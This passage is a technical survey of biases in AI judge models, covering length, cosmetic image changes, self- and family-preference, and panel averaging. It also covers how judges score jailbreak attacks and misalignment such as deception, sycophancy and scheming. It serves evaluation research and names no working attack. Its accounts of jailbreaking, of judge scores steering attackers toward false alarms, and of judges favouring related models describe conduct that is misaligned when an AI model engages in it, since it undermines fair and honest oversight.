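The direction of length bias can vary between models. A second paper called *Judging the Judges* (2026), which evaluates ways to reduce bias in model judges, tested five text-only judges on answers padded with extra words. Three preferred the padded version, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was complete and the shorter one had been cut off. A blanket penalty for length would therefore correct some judges and make others worse, and could penalise answers that are longer for good reason.

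### Cosmetic changes to images

When the candidates are images, superficial features can have a similar effect. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, asked eight multimodal judges to score how well 500 generated images matched their instructions. The researchers then altered the images' appearance or presentation without improving the match. The alterations raised the scores given by all eight judges in each of the five subject areas tested.

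Larger models were not consistently less affected, and GPT-4o-mini was sometimes less affected than GPT-4o. Combining several alterations strengthened the effect, and warnings in the prompt reduced it only partly. The alterations also influenced direct comparisons between two images, so a cosmetic change to one candidate can affect which one wins. If developers train an image generator on such scores, it may learn to produce these features instead of following instructions more closely.

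MM-JudgeBias shows that harmless image changes also shift the scores of written answers. At the average BC of 0.835, an answer originally scored 8 would move by a little over one point. Part of that movement is ordinary variation between runs, and BC does not record whether scores rose or fell.

An irrelevant image can make a multimodal judge's labels less stable. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) found this by having thirteen judges label text with and without an image that had no bearing on the correct label. To check that the wording of the prompt was not responsible, the study also ran a version that kept the image and removed only the instruction to ignore it.

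## Preference for related models, and what a panel of judges adds

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards related models, such as an earlier version or a model built on the same base. A high score alone does not show either preference, because the output may be better. In the magazine case, GPT-4V ranked its own answer, C, first, but Gemini, which had no such reason to favour C, also ranked it first. Gemini ranked its own answer, D, second, and GPT-4V ranked it last.

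### Separating preference from quality

Suppose models X and Y answer the same questions, and each then scores both sets of answers out of 10. People score them too.

| Who scores | X's answers | Y's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Model Y | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| People | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2 |

Model X gives its own answers two points more than it gives Y's, and one point more than Y gives them. Both comparisons suggest self-preference. But Y also puts X's answers two points ahead, and X is a point more lenient with everything. The adjusted figure subtracts one judge's gap from the other's:

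(8 - 6) - (7 - 5) = 0.

The adjusted figure would be 1 if X had given its own answers a 9, but also if Y had given its own answers a 6, so the two judges' scores alone cannot show which judge is biased. Comparing them with people's scores can, because people put the gap at two points and only the biased judge would give a different gap.

People's scores also reveal a preference that both judges share. If people had given both sets of answers a 7, the adjusted figure would still be 0, even though both judges would be overrating X's answers relative to Y's.

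With more models and judges, a regression can make the same adjustment. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine text-only judges to 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness. Their model is

judge's score = constant + judge's strictness + b × human score + self term + family term + quality being rated + error.

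The factor b, which differs between judges, measures how closely a judge follows the human scores. The self term applies only when a judge scores its own answer, and the family term only when it scores a related model's answer. For example, if b is 0.8, the self term is 0.25 and there are no other adjustments, a judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer that people scored 0.50. It gives 0.65 to its own answer with the same human score.

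GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured answers from related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The human scores used to correct for answer quality are noisy, so if a judge's answers are better than average, some of that quality will remain in the estimate of its self-preference.

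Questions with verifiable answers avoid this problem because a program can check whether the judge's preferred answer is right. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites work by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, who found that most of strong judges' self-preference on such tasks was warranted because their answers were correct.

### Twelve multimodal models scoring one another's captions

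The broadest multimodal evidence concerns image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. The same models then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with the image alone and once with human-written captions as references, producing about 1.3 million scores.

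Raw averages are hard to compare because some judges are much stricter than others. With references, DeepSeek-VL2's average score was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Molmo's was 0.49. The researchers therefore standardised the scores twice. Let s(g,j) be judge j's average score for captions by model g. The first step puts all judges on the same scale:

z(g,j) = [s(g,j) - judge j's mean] / judge j's standard deviation.

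The second step compares the judges' opinions of one model's captions:

p(g,j) = [z(g,j) - mean of z for model g] / standard deviation of z for model g.

The self-preference score, p(g,g), measures how many standard deviations higher a model rates its own captions than the average judge rates them.

| Judge | With reference captions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
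| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

The twelfth model, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 1.26 without references and also had a positive score with them. If the judges had treated their own captions like any others, about half of the scores would have been negative, so all 12 are very unlikely to be positive by chance.

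In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's caption described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges scored the caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it the maximum score, 0.24 above its average for its own captions.

Reference captions did not reliably reduce self-preference. Compared with the image alone, they lowered the self-preference scores of four judges in the table, raised those of six and left InternVL's almost unchanged. Part of the increase may arise because self-preference is measured in standard deviations. If references bring the judges' opinions closer together, the standard deviation shrinks, and the same advantage in points produces a higher self-preference score.

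With 12 judges, no self-preference score can exceed 3.32 (the square root of 11). InternVL's score is near that limit, but this doesn't show how many points it adds to its own captions. One unusual judge can also distort another's score. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen's captions so low that the spread of ratings widened, which shrank Qwen's self-preference score. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's score with references rises from 0.49 to 0.93.

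The evidence for family preference is weaker. Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision are the four models that use a Qwen language model as their base. Of the 12 scores they gave one another, nine were above the average judge's. If each score had an even chance of being above average, nine or more would be above it about 7% of the time. But of all 495 possible groups of four models, only one other group had more above-average scores, so the pattern is probably more than chance.

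LLaVA-1.5 also favoured its successors, LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that links the model's image and language parts. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, although their developers have not described them as related. Koyama and colleagues could not determine the cause because GPT-4o's training data is secret.

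The method treats the average judgment of the 12 judges as a caption's quality, so it cannot detect a preference they all share. It also covers only short captions, and self-preference may be stronger or weaker for longer answers about images.

### A same-family lift in text-only panels

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text-only judges from four open model families prefer answers from their own family. Each judge compared answers from all four families in pairs, in both orders, for 194 prompts. The answers from a judge's own family came from other models in that family, never from the judge itself. A win earned one point, and if the winner changed with the order, each side earned half a point.

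| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The lift measures how support for the same candidate changes with the judge. Comparing one judge's support for different candidates is misleading because the candidates' answers differ in quality. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, while Yi's judge gave its relatives' answers slightly less support than the rest. This makes Yi's judge look unbiased, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set and Yi's the weakest. After accounting for that difference, the two families have the same lift.

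Human judgments of quality did not explain the preference for related models. On the 248 comparisons where two human annotators agreed and all four judges had verdicts, adding the human label to a regression barely changed the family term, which went from 0.370 to 0.382.

Familiarity may explain more. A judge assigns a probability to each word of an answer, and on average these probabilities were about twice as high for answers from related models as for answers from other families. Adding this measure to the regression cut the family term by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference, because judges might also assign higher probabilities to better answers.

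Position bias probably hides some of the preference for related models. Swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and the half-point rule removes any sign of favour from those pairs. The average lift was 21.1 points among pairs with a stable winner, compared with 6.7 overall. However, the stable pairs are a selected group that gives more weight to the more consistent judges.

A 6.7-point lift is enough to change close results. On one version of the AlpacaEval leaderboard, eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were smaller than that.

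### Mild leniency, and studies that find little

Family preference can also affect safety verdicts. In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) had three text-only judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) rate responses to prompts involving risks to children. They fitted a regression to 7,489 verdicts, with terms for each judge's strictness and for each responding model.

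Judges were less likely to call a response unacceptable when it came from a model in their own family. The coefficient was -0.350, which multiplies the odds of rejection by 0.70. If an unrelated judge would reject a response 30% of the time, a related one would reject it about 23% of the time.

The adjustment did not change the broad order of the models, because the gap between the best and the worst was about five times as large as this effect. The coefficients for Gemini, Grok and Kimi were much closer, from 0.92 to 1.03, so leniency towards one of them could determine their order.

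*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) found no notable family preference when Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded reports by 23 models that had investigated hacked computers. The judges differed mainly in strictness, and GPT was the strictest. They checked each report against a detailed list of expected findings, which may explain the lack of family preference, since such a list leaves less room for taste than an open question about which answer is better.

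Żatuchin re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five text-only models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film. The own-model premium is the extra share of choices a model gives to its own text, after allowing for how often all the models choose that text and how often that model chooses machine-written text in general.

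| Subject | Own-model premium |
|---|---|
| Products | 1.3 points |
| Paper abstracts | -1.0 points |
| Films | 5.4 points |
| All three together | 1.9 points |

None of these is clearly different from zero. The 95% interval for the combined figure runs from -0.8 to 4.6 points. The design would reliably detect only a premium of about 3.4 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller preference.

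Position bias can also look like self-preference, or hide it, in a single comparison. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 19.5 points less often than it chose other models' descriptions, but its choice depended on the order for 72% of its own descriptions and only 26% of the others. Choices that depend on the order pull the selection rate towards 50%. Among items where the order made no difference, the model chose its own descriptions 1.9 points more often than the others.

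The preference that all five models shared was much larger. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. The analysis uses the original study's public data.

Other text-only results that Żatuchin cites are mixed. Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine penalised them. Roytburg and colleagues found that only about half of previously reported cases of self-preference passed a stricter test.

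Self-preference seems to vary a lot between judges, so an average over several models can be close to zero even when some of them are clearly biased. Studies of model families also measure something different from studies of a model's own text. These two differences help reconcile the findings. It seems reasonable to expect a related judge to favor a candidate by a few points, and to measure this bias for the particular judge and task when candidates are close.

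### What averaging removes

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by averaging their scores or taking a vote. Suppose each of k judges reports a candidate's true quality plus an error with variance v, and the errors of any two judges have covariance c. The covariance is 0 if their errors are unrelated and v if they are identical. The sum of the errors has variance kv + k(k-1)c. Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so the panel's error has variance

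v/k + (k-1)c/k.

The first part shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. The second approaches c, which no number of judges can remove. With v = 1:

| Judges | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

At c = 0.6, three judges achieve most of the possible improvement, and adding 18 more helps little. Adding judges does not reduce a constant bias they all share at all, so if every judge overrates long answers by half a point, the panel does too.

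A judge's strictness cancels out in a ranking when the same judges score all the candidates, but not if one judge's reply for one candidate is unreadable. Losing the strictest judge's score would raise that candidate's average regardless of its quality.

Agreement between judges can't show whether they are right or share a mistake. In the security study by Wang, Chen and colleagues, any two judges gave the same score on 72% to 75% of the items. Stronger evidence came from a human expert who graded a sample without seeing the judges' scores, and whose scores had a correlation of 0.96 with theirs. There was only one expert, though, and another might have graded differently.

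### Ten questions that every judge missed

All 21 judges missed the authors' claimed winner on 10 VisionQ questions, a multimodal example of shared errors. Self-preference cannot explain these errors, because none of the judges produced the candidates. If every judge had been only as accurate as the worst one (39.8%) and their errors had been independent, the expected number of questions that all 21 missed would have been 0.007.

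A median of 17 judges also picked the same other crop on these questions. If they had been guessing among the crops the authors did not favour, they would have split roughly 7-7-7 on a question with four options, or 10-11 on one with three. Vu and colleagues drew their judges from ten model families, so even a very mixed panel would have agreed almost completely on these answers.

But human raters sometimes agreed with the judges on these questions, so if a panel unanimously contradicts a reference, there is good reason to check the reference as well as the panel.

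### When to mix families

A panel should mix model families when the candidates come from models related to some of the judges, or when judges from one family tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge's error variance is 1, and the covariance between two judges' errors is 0.6 within a family but 0.2 between families. The average of three judges then has an error variance of 0.73 if they come from one family and 0.47 if they come from three different families.

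Mixing judges from different model families also dilutes each judge's preference for its own family. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the Gemma judge gave Gemma 8.4 points more support than the other judges did. In a panel of four equally weighted judges, this raises Gemma's average by 2.1 points, while the Llama judge raises Llama's by only 0.8. Giving every family one judge therefore reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it, and a candidate with no related judge on the panel gets no such increase.

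A comparison between two candidates is cleaner if it uses only judges related to neither. If the judges score each candidate separately, leaving out a different judge for each candidate makes the comparison depend on how strict each judge is, so the scores need standardising first. When there are too few unrelated judges, a developer can at least report the result with and without the related ones. In the four-family study, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate gave a different outcome from the balanced panel on 18.5% of pairs. Other differences between the judges, such as position bias, probably explain some of those changes.

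A mixed panel can still be worse than its best member. With two judges, the error variance of their average is (v1 + v2 + 2c)/4, where v1 and v2 are the judges' error variances and c is the covariance of their errors. If the strong judge has a variance of 1, the weak one 4, and c is 0.5, the average has a variance of 1.5. Unequal weights can help. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights that best matched human labels, which were 70% for Claude, 25% for GPT and 5% for Gemini. Cohen's kappa with the labels was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for equal weights, but they chose and tested the weights on the same labels, which inflates the result. A panel dominated by one judge also offers little protection against that judge's preferences.

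Koyama and colleagues tested a weighted panel of five multimodal models on captions, with weights fitted to human scores. The panel's standardised scores for the 12 captioning models ranged from -0.90 to 0.67, while the models' scores for their own captions ranged from 0.86 to 3.03. The panel sharply reduced favouritism but hardly improved agreement with people. Compared with GPT-4o alone, Kendall's tau rose from 0.561 to 0.564 on one set of human-rated captions and fell from 0.615 to 0.590 on another. The panel also requires five models to score every caption.

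A panel, whatever its mix of judges, cannot supply evidence that all of them lack, such as the original of an edited photo, or correct a bias they all share, such as the preference for machine-written product descriptions. The judges confidently agree when they make these errors, so a developer who sends only split votes to human reviewers will miss them. Reviewers also need to see a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

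## Using one model to score adversarial behaviour in others

Safety testers often compare models by how easily they misbehave. They send each model requests it should refuse, or put it in situations where lying or sabotage would help it reach a goal, and have a judge label what it does. The models under test, called targets, are the candidates. Sorting them by attack success rate, the share of attempts the judge marks as successful, gives an N-way ranking.

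The judge scores each reply separately, so the order of the targets cannot affect its verdicts. Its mistakes can still favour one target over another, because models refuse, hedge and ramble in different ways. A panel of judges won't fix this bias if its members mis-score the same styles.

### From labels to a ranking

Testers first have to decide what counts as a successful attack. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on six multimodal models, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. GPT-5.2 worked from text alone, reading only the harmful goal and the target's latest reply. It gave each reply one of five labels, from full compliance to no usable response. Under one multi-turn attack, Gemini 3 Flash complied fully in 27% of runs and at least partly in 83%. Counting partial compliance as success moves it from the fourth most vulnerable of the six models to the second, with no change to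 the labels.

Misbehaviour rates also depend on how refusals are counted. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used two text-only judges to measure eight kinds of misbehaviour in models that had become misaligned after training on a narrow task. For dangerous requests, they counted a refusal as good behaviour. For deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), they left refusals out of the total, because a refusal gives the judge nothing to check. If a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and deceives on 10, its deception rate is 10% when refusals are included in the total and 20% when they are left out.

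Sometimes the judge returns no label. Content filters blocked some of GPT-5.2's judging calls, and Wang, Lin and colleagues had people read 30 of the affected replies. All 30 were refusals, so dropping them hid no successful attacks. However, another judge's filter might block the most harmful replies.

A single misbehaviour score can also hide what a model does wrong. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and ran a widely used eight-question test on each resulting model. Of the 1,317 pairs of trained models with the same misalignment rate on that test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase.

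### How a judge's errors change the rate

Let p be the true rate, the share of attempts on which the target really misbehaves. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly marks as successes. Real successes add p × TPR to the observed rate, and failed attempts add (1 - p) × FPR, so

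observed rate = p × TPR + (1 - p) × FPR.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes for both of two targets, but raises false alarms more often on target A's replies.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 20% |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Contribution of real successes | 9% | 18% |
| Contribution of false alarms | 18% | 4% |
| Observed rate | 27% | 22% |

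Target A misbehaves half as often as B but looks worse, because two thirds of its apparent successes are false alarms.

If the tester knows the error rates, the formula can run backwards. Subtracting the FPR from both sides leaves p × (TPR - FPR) on the right, so

p = (observed rate - FPR) / (TPR - FPR).

For A this gives (0.27 - 0.20) / 0.70, or 10%, and for B (0.22 - 0.05) / 0.85, or 20%. A judge whose TPR equals its FPR marks real and failed attempts equally often, so no correction can recover the true rate from its labels.

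The correction has to use the judge's error rates on each target separately. A tester who checked the judge on a mixture of both targets' replies might use an FPR of 0.125 for both. The corrected rates would then be 19% for A and 12% for B, still in the wrong order. Using the same error rates for every target cannot change a ranking as long as the TPR is above the FPR, because the correction subtracts the same number from every observed rate and divides the results by the same positive number.

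A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still misstate the difference between them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right on 80% of each system's replies, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

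False positives distort low success rates most, because nearly every attempt is a failure that the judge could wrongly mark as a success. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, a true rate of 1% is measured as 5.9%. Repeated attempts increase the error if one marked reply is enough to count a request as a success. Suppose a target never complies and the judge wrongly marks 2% of its replies, independently of one another. The observed success rate is then 18% with ten attempts per request and 64% with 50.

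### Rankings that reversed when the judge changed

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2024 study of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. A rule-based program put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks instead, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order. Sonnet's rate fell by only 4 points while Haiku's rose by 40, so at least one judge must have had very different error rates on the two models. Without human labels, these figures can't show which order was right.

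*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger reversal with two text-only judges and five targets. The judges were Llama Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe content, and a small GPT model. DeepSeek-7B was the most vulnerable target according to Llama Guard's labels, with an attack success rate of 83%, but the least vulnerable according to the GPT judge's, at 27%. Kendall's tau between the two judges' rankings is -0.6.

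People also labelled a sample of each target's replies. The published agreement rates, kappas and false-positive rates fit samples of 149 replies per target, and together they imply these figures:

| Target | Harmful, according to people | Llama Guard TPR | Llama Guard FPR | GPT judge TPR | GPT judge FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 81% | 56% | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93% | 78% | 0% | 92% | 18% |
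| DeepSeek-7B | 90% | 81% | 60% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 91% | 2% | 26% | 2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 70% | 76% | 18% | 89% | 13% |

The GPT judge flagged about nine in ten of the harmful replies from GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini, but almost none of those from DeepSeek. Its ranking therefore mostly reflects how well it detected each target's harmful replies.

Llama Guard wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless replies from two targets, yet in this sample its ranking differs from the human ranking on only one pair. This is because people considered most of the replies harmful, which left few chances for false alarms. The same error rates would matter much more on a test where most attacks fail. The false positive rates for Qwen3, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek are also rough estimates, since each is based on 9 to 15 harmless replies.

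### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support their conclusions, even if the judge makes no errors. Their first condition for a valid comparison is that both rates estimate the same quantity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one would not meet this condition, however many patients it had.

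One of their examples is a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. For its own attack, the paper generated 392 replies per request and had a scoring model pick the most promising one, while the rival was given a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. The gap is therefore weak evidence of which attack is better per attempt.

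The requests may also be a poor test. In a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. They also reviewed ten of its requests that were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, and found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly allowed in two. A model that answers harmless requests gets a higher attack success rate even if the judge applies its instructions perfectly.

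The compliance rate also depends on which model writes the attacks. When Wang, Lin and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker, the average rate of full compliance under one attack rose from 25% to 69% on the same 50 goals. Two studies that use different attackers can therefore report very different rates for the same target.

Chouldechova and colleagues' second condition is that the judge must measure the chosen quantity accurately for every target and attack. They mention that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook one older Claude model's distinctive safe responses for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend publishing the judge's error rates for each target and attack, and correcting the results where the rates differ.

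### Changes of attack, model and type of harm

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tests whether judges stay accurate across different attacks, targets and types of harm. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreaking benchmark, and used five attack methods, one of which sent the request unchanged. The targets were four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Four text-only safety judges labelled the replies: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

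People rated 6,642 replies on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers who had passed a qualifying quiz to do the rest. When the researchers checked 90 of the labelling assignments, they agreed with the labels 95% of the time on whether a reply was harmful.

On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of target and attack, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. For unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Replies to unmodified requests were among the hardest to judge when Llama was the target but considerably easier when Gemma was, so a judge's accuracy on one target did not predict its accuracy on another.

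Changing the cut-off for a harmful verdict would not have helped much. When JailJudge scored Llama's replies, the chance that it scored a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% across attacks, compared with 50% for guessing.

Accuracy also varied with the type of harm, as did agreement between judges. When Song and colleagues compared two text-only judges on DeepSeek-7B's replies, the judges agreed 91% of the time about financial theft but only 22% of the time about unlicensed legal advice.

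The near-chance results apply to an unusually hard set of replies. People labelled only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful, so the set contained few plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. A judge can have high overall accuracy and still be unreliable when it labels an attack successful. Suppose an attack produces 900 plain refusals and 100 difficult replies, 50 of which are harmful. A judge that labels every refusal correctly and guesses on the rest is right about 95% of the time, but only about 25 of the roughly 50 replies it marks as harmful really are.

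People agreed with only 1,437 (22%) of the first judge's 6,642 harmful labels. Some attacks contribute many of these false alarms because they generate up to 10,000 replies per request and need only one to be marked as harmful. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its harmful labels that are right. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction.

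That correction covers only half of the problem, because it leaves out the harmful replies that the judge missed. The full version is

p = observed rate × precision + (1 - observed rate) × miss share,

where the miss share is the proportion of replies labelled harmless that are really harmful. The study has no estimate of it, since people never saw the replies that the first judge passed as harmless. If the miss share is much higher for one attack than another, correcting only for precision can also put them in the wrong order.

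Agreement among the judges was a poor sign that they were right. For some requests, they were nearly unanimous and still usually wrong. Three of the four judges were each right on 51% to 59% of replies overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, these two accuracy rates would have been about the same.

The researchers also propose testing only on the 41 requests that judges label most accurately, which raises average accuracy from 57% to 70%. Part of that gain probably comes from using the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. A test limited to harms that are easy to label could also miss subtler ones.

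### Labelling replies to images

Multimodal judges face an extra difficulty when a request is harmful only in combination with an image. "I am going to print a million of these" is harmless with a photo of a poster but suggests counterfeiting with a photo of a banknote. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki et al., 2026) tested five multimodal models with 80 requests of this kind each. Two native speakers rated each reply from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 meaning unsafe, and a third person settled disagreements.

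Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o then judged the replies with and without the image, and with and without a human-written reference answer. The last column below is the number of replies the judge called unsafe divided by the number that people called unsafe. This equals the second column divided by the third.

| Judge and input | Unsafe replies it caught | Precision of its unsafe labels | Its unsafe count relative to people's |
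|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, text only | 28% | 45% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, image | 32% | 58% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text and reference | 51% | 44% | 1.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, image and reference | 48% | 56% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 24% | 37% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, image | 34% | 45% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, text and reference | 60% | 32% | 1.88 |
| GPT-4o, image and reference | 70% | 30% | 2.33 |

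Without a reference answer, both judges missed about two thirds or more of the unsafe replies, even when they could see the image. Adding the reference helped more than adding the image, raising Cohen's kappa between judge and people from 0.20-0.30 to 0.45-0.55, which is still below the 0.68 between the two human raters. The image improved Gemini's labels both with and without a reference, but it did not change GPT-4o's overall score when GPT-4o had a reference. This may be because the reference answer often names the danger that the image shows.

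The reference answer also made GPT-4o much too strict. The number of unsafe replies it reported rose from about three quarters to more than twice the number people reported. People considered roughly one reply in ten unsafe, so GPT-4o's false positive rate must have risen from about 5% to just under 20%. Noe and colleagues found that the model was penalising safe but very short replies, such as a bare "no", for lacking the detail in the reference.

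These false alarms affect some targets more than others. One of the five, the Japanese model LLM-JP-4-VL, often gave such short replies, so GPT-4o would make it look less safe than it is. GPT-4o erred in the other direction on GPT-5, a related model, scoring its replies an average of 0.85 points higher than people did. Before using GPT-4o to rank these targets, a developer would need to measure its errors on each one.

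### When one model is attacker, target and judge

A single model can write the attacks, receive them and judge the results, and each combination of roles creates its own problem. A model that fails to identify a request as dangerous may both comply with it and label its own reply harmless. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 requests but labels 12 of those replies harmless. It will report its own compliance rate as 8%. If it correctly judges a rival that complies with 15 requests, the rival will look almost twice as vulnerable despite being safer. This can happen even if the judge does not favour its own style.

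When the judge's scores guide the attacker, the attack can score higher by finding replies that the judge wrongly labels as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked several attacks as they progressed and found that human ratings of harm did not consistently rise. More attempts gave the attacks more chances to trigger a false alarm without making the replies more dangerous.

Wang, Lin and colleagues faced this conflict because GPT-4o wrote their attacks and was also one of the six targets. They compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as judges on 190 replies, using the same text-only prompt. GPT-4o labelled 23 replies (12.1%) as full compliance, and GPT-5.2 labelled 9 (4.7%). GPT-5.2 gave the lower label in all 14 disagreements about full compliance. They chose GPT-5.2 because it was stricter about what counts as a success and had no other role in the study.

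The comparison alone doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was right about those 14 replies, or that GPT-4o's role caused the difference. A later check against human labels suggests that even GPT-5.2 marks full compliance too often. Across 140 replies, people agreed with only 58% of its full-compliance labels, and their reservations were usually about how complete the help was. Two people who labelled 50 of the replies also disagreed fairly often about what counted as full compliance (kappa = 0.56), so there may be no single true rate.

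GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o come from the same developer, so the researchers compared GPT-5.2 with WildGuard, an open safety classifier from a different model family. On direct requests, the two judges agreed on whether a reply fully complied in 98.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.65. On multi-turn attacks, agreement fell to 62.1% and kappa to 0.28, partly because WildGuard also counted partial compliance as harmful. When the researchers counted partial compliance as harmful in GPT-5.2's scores too, kappa rose to 0.53. Agreement between judges on simple requests may therefore be much weaker evidence of reliability on the attacks that matter most.

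### Studies in which judges agreed with people

Judges have done better in some studies of deception and other misalignment. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation, scheming and other behaviour. In one scenario, a user keeps pressing the model to endorse a business plan that loses money on every customer. Claude Opus 4.5 read the text of each conversation and scored it from 1 to 5, using a list of desired and undesired behaviours written for that scenario.

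Fifty people rated 50 conversations, with five raters for each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average human score, and 84% were within one point of it. The sample was reasonably demanding because the judge had given 30 of the conversations a borderline score of 3 or 4.

Petrova and Burden also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 conversations. GPT-5.2 scored more harshly than Claude, averaging 3.43 against 4.06, but their scores correlated at 0.77. All three judges rated Claude models above the others by similar margins: 0.34 points for the Claude judge, 0.39 for GPT-5.2 and 0.35 for Gemini. The Claude judge therefore seems not to have given Claude models a special advantage.

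These results support the broad ranking. Average scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66, and random errors like those in the human check would shift an average over 904 scenarios by only about 0.02 points. But errors specific to one model would not average out, and 50 conversations spread over 24 models is only about two per model, which is too few to detect them. The top two models were 0.01 points apart, so random error alone makes their order uncertain.

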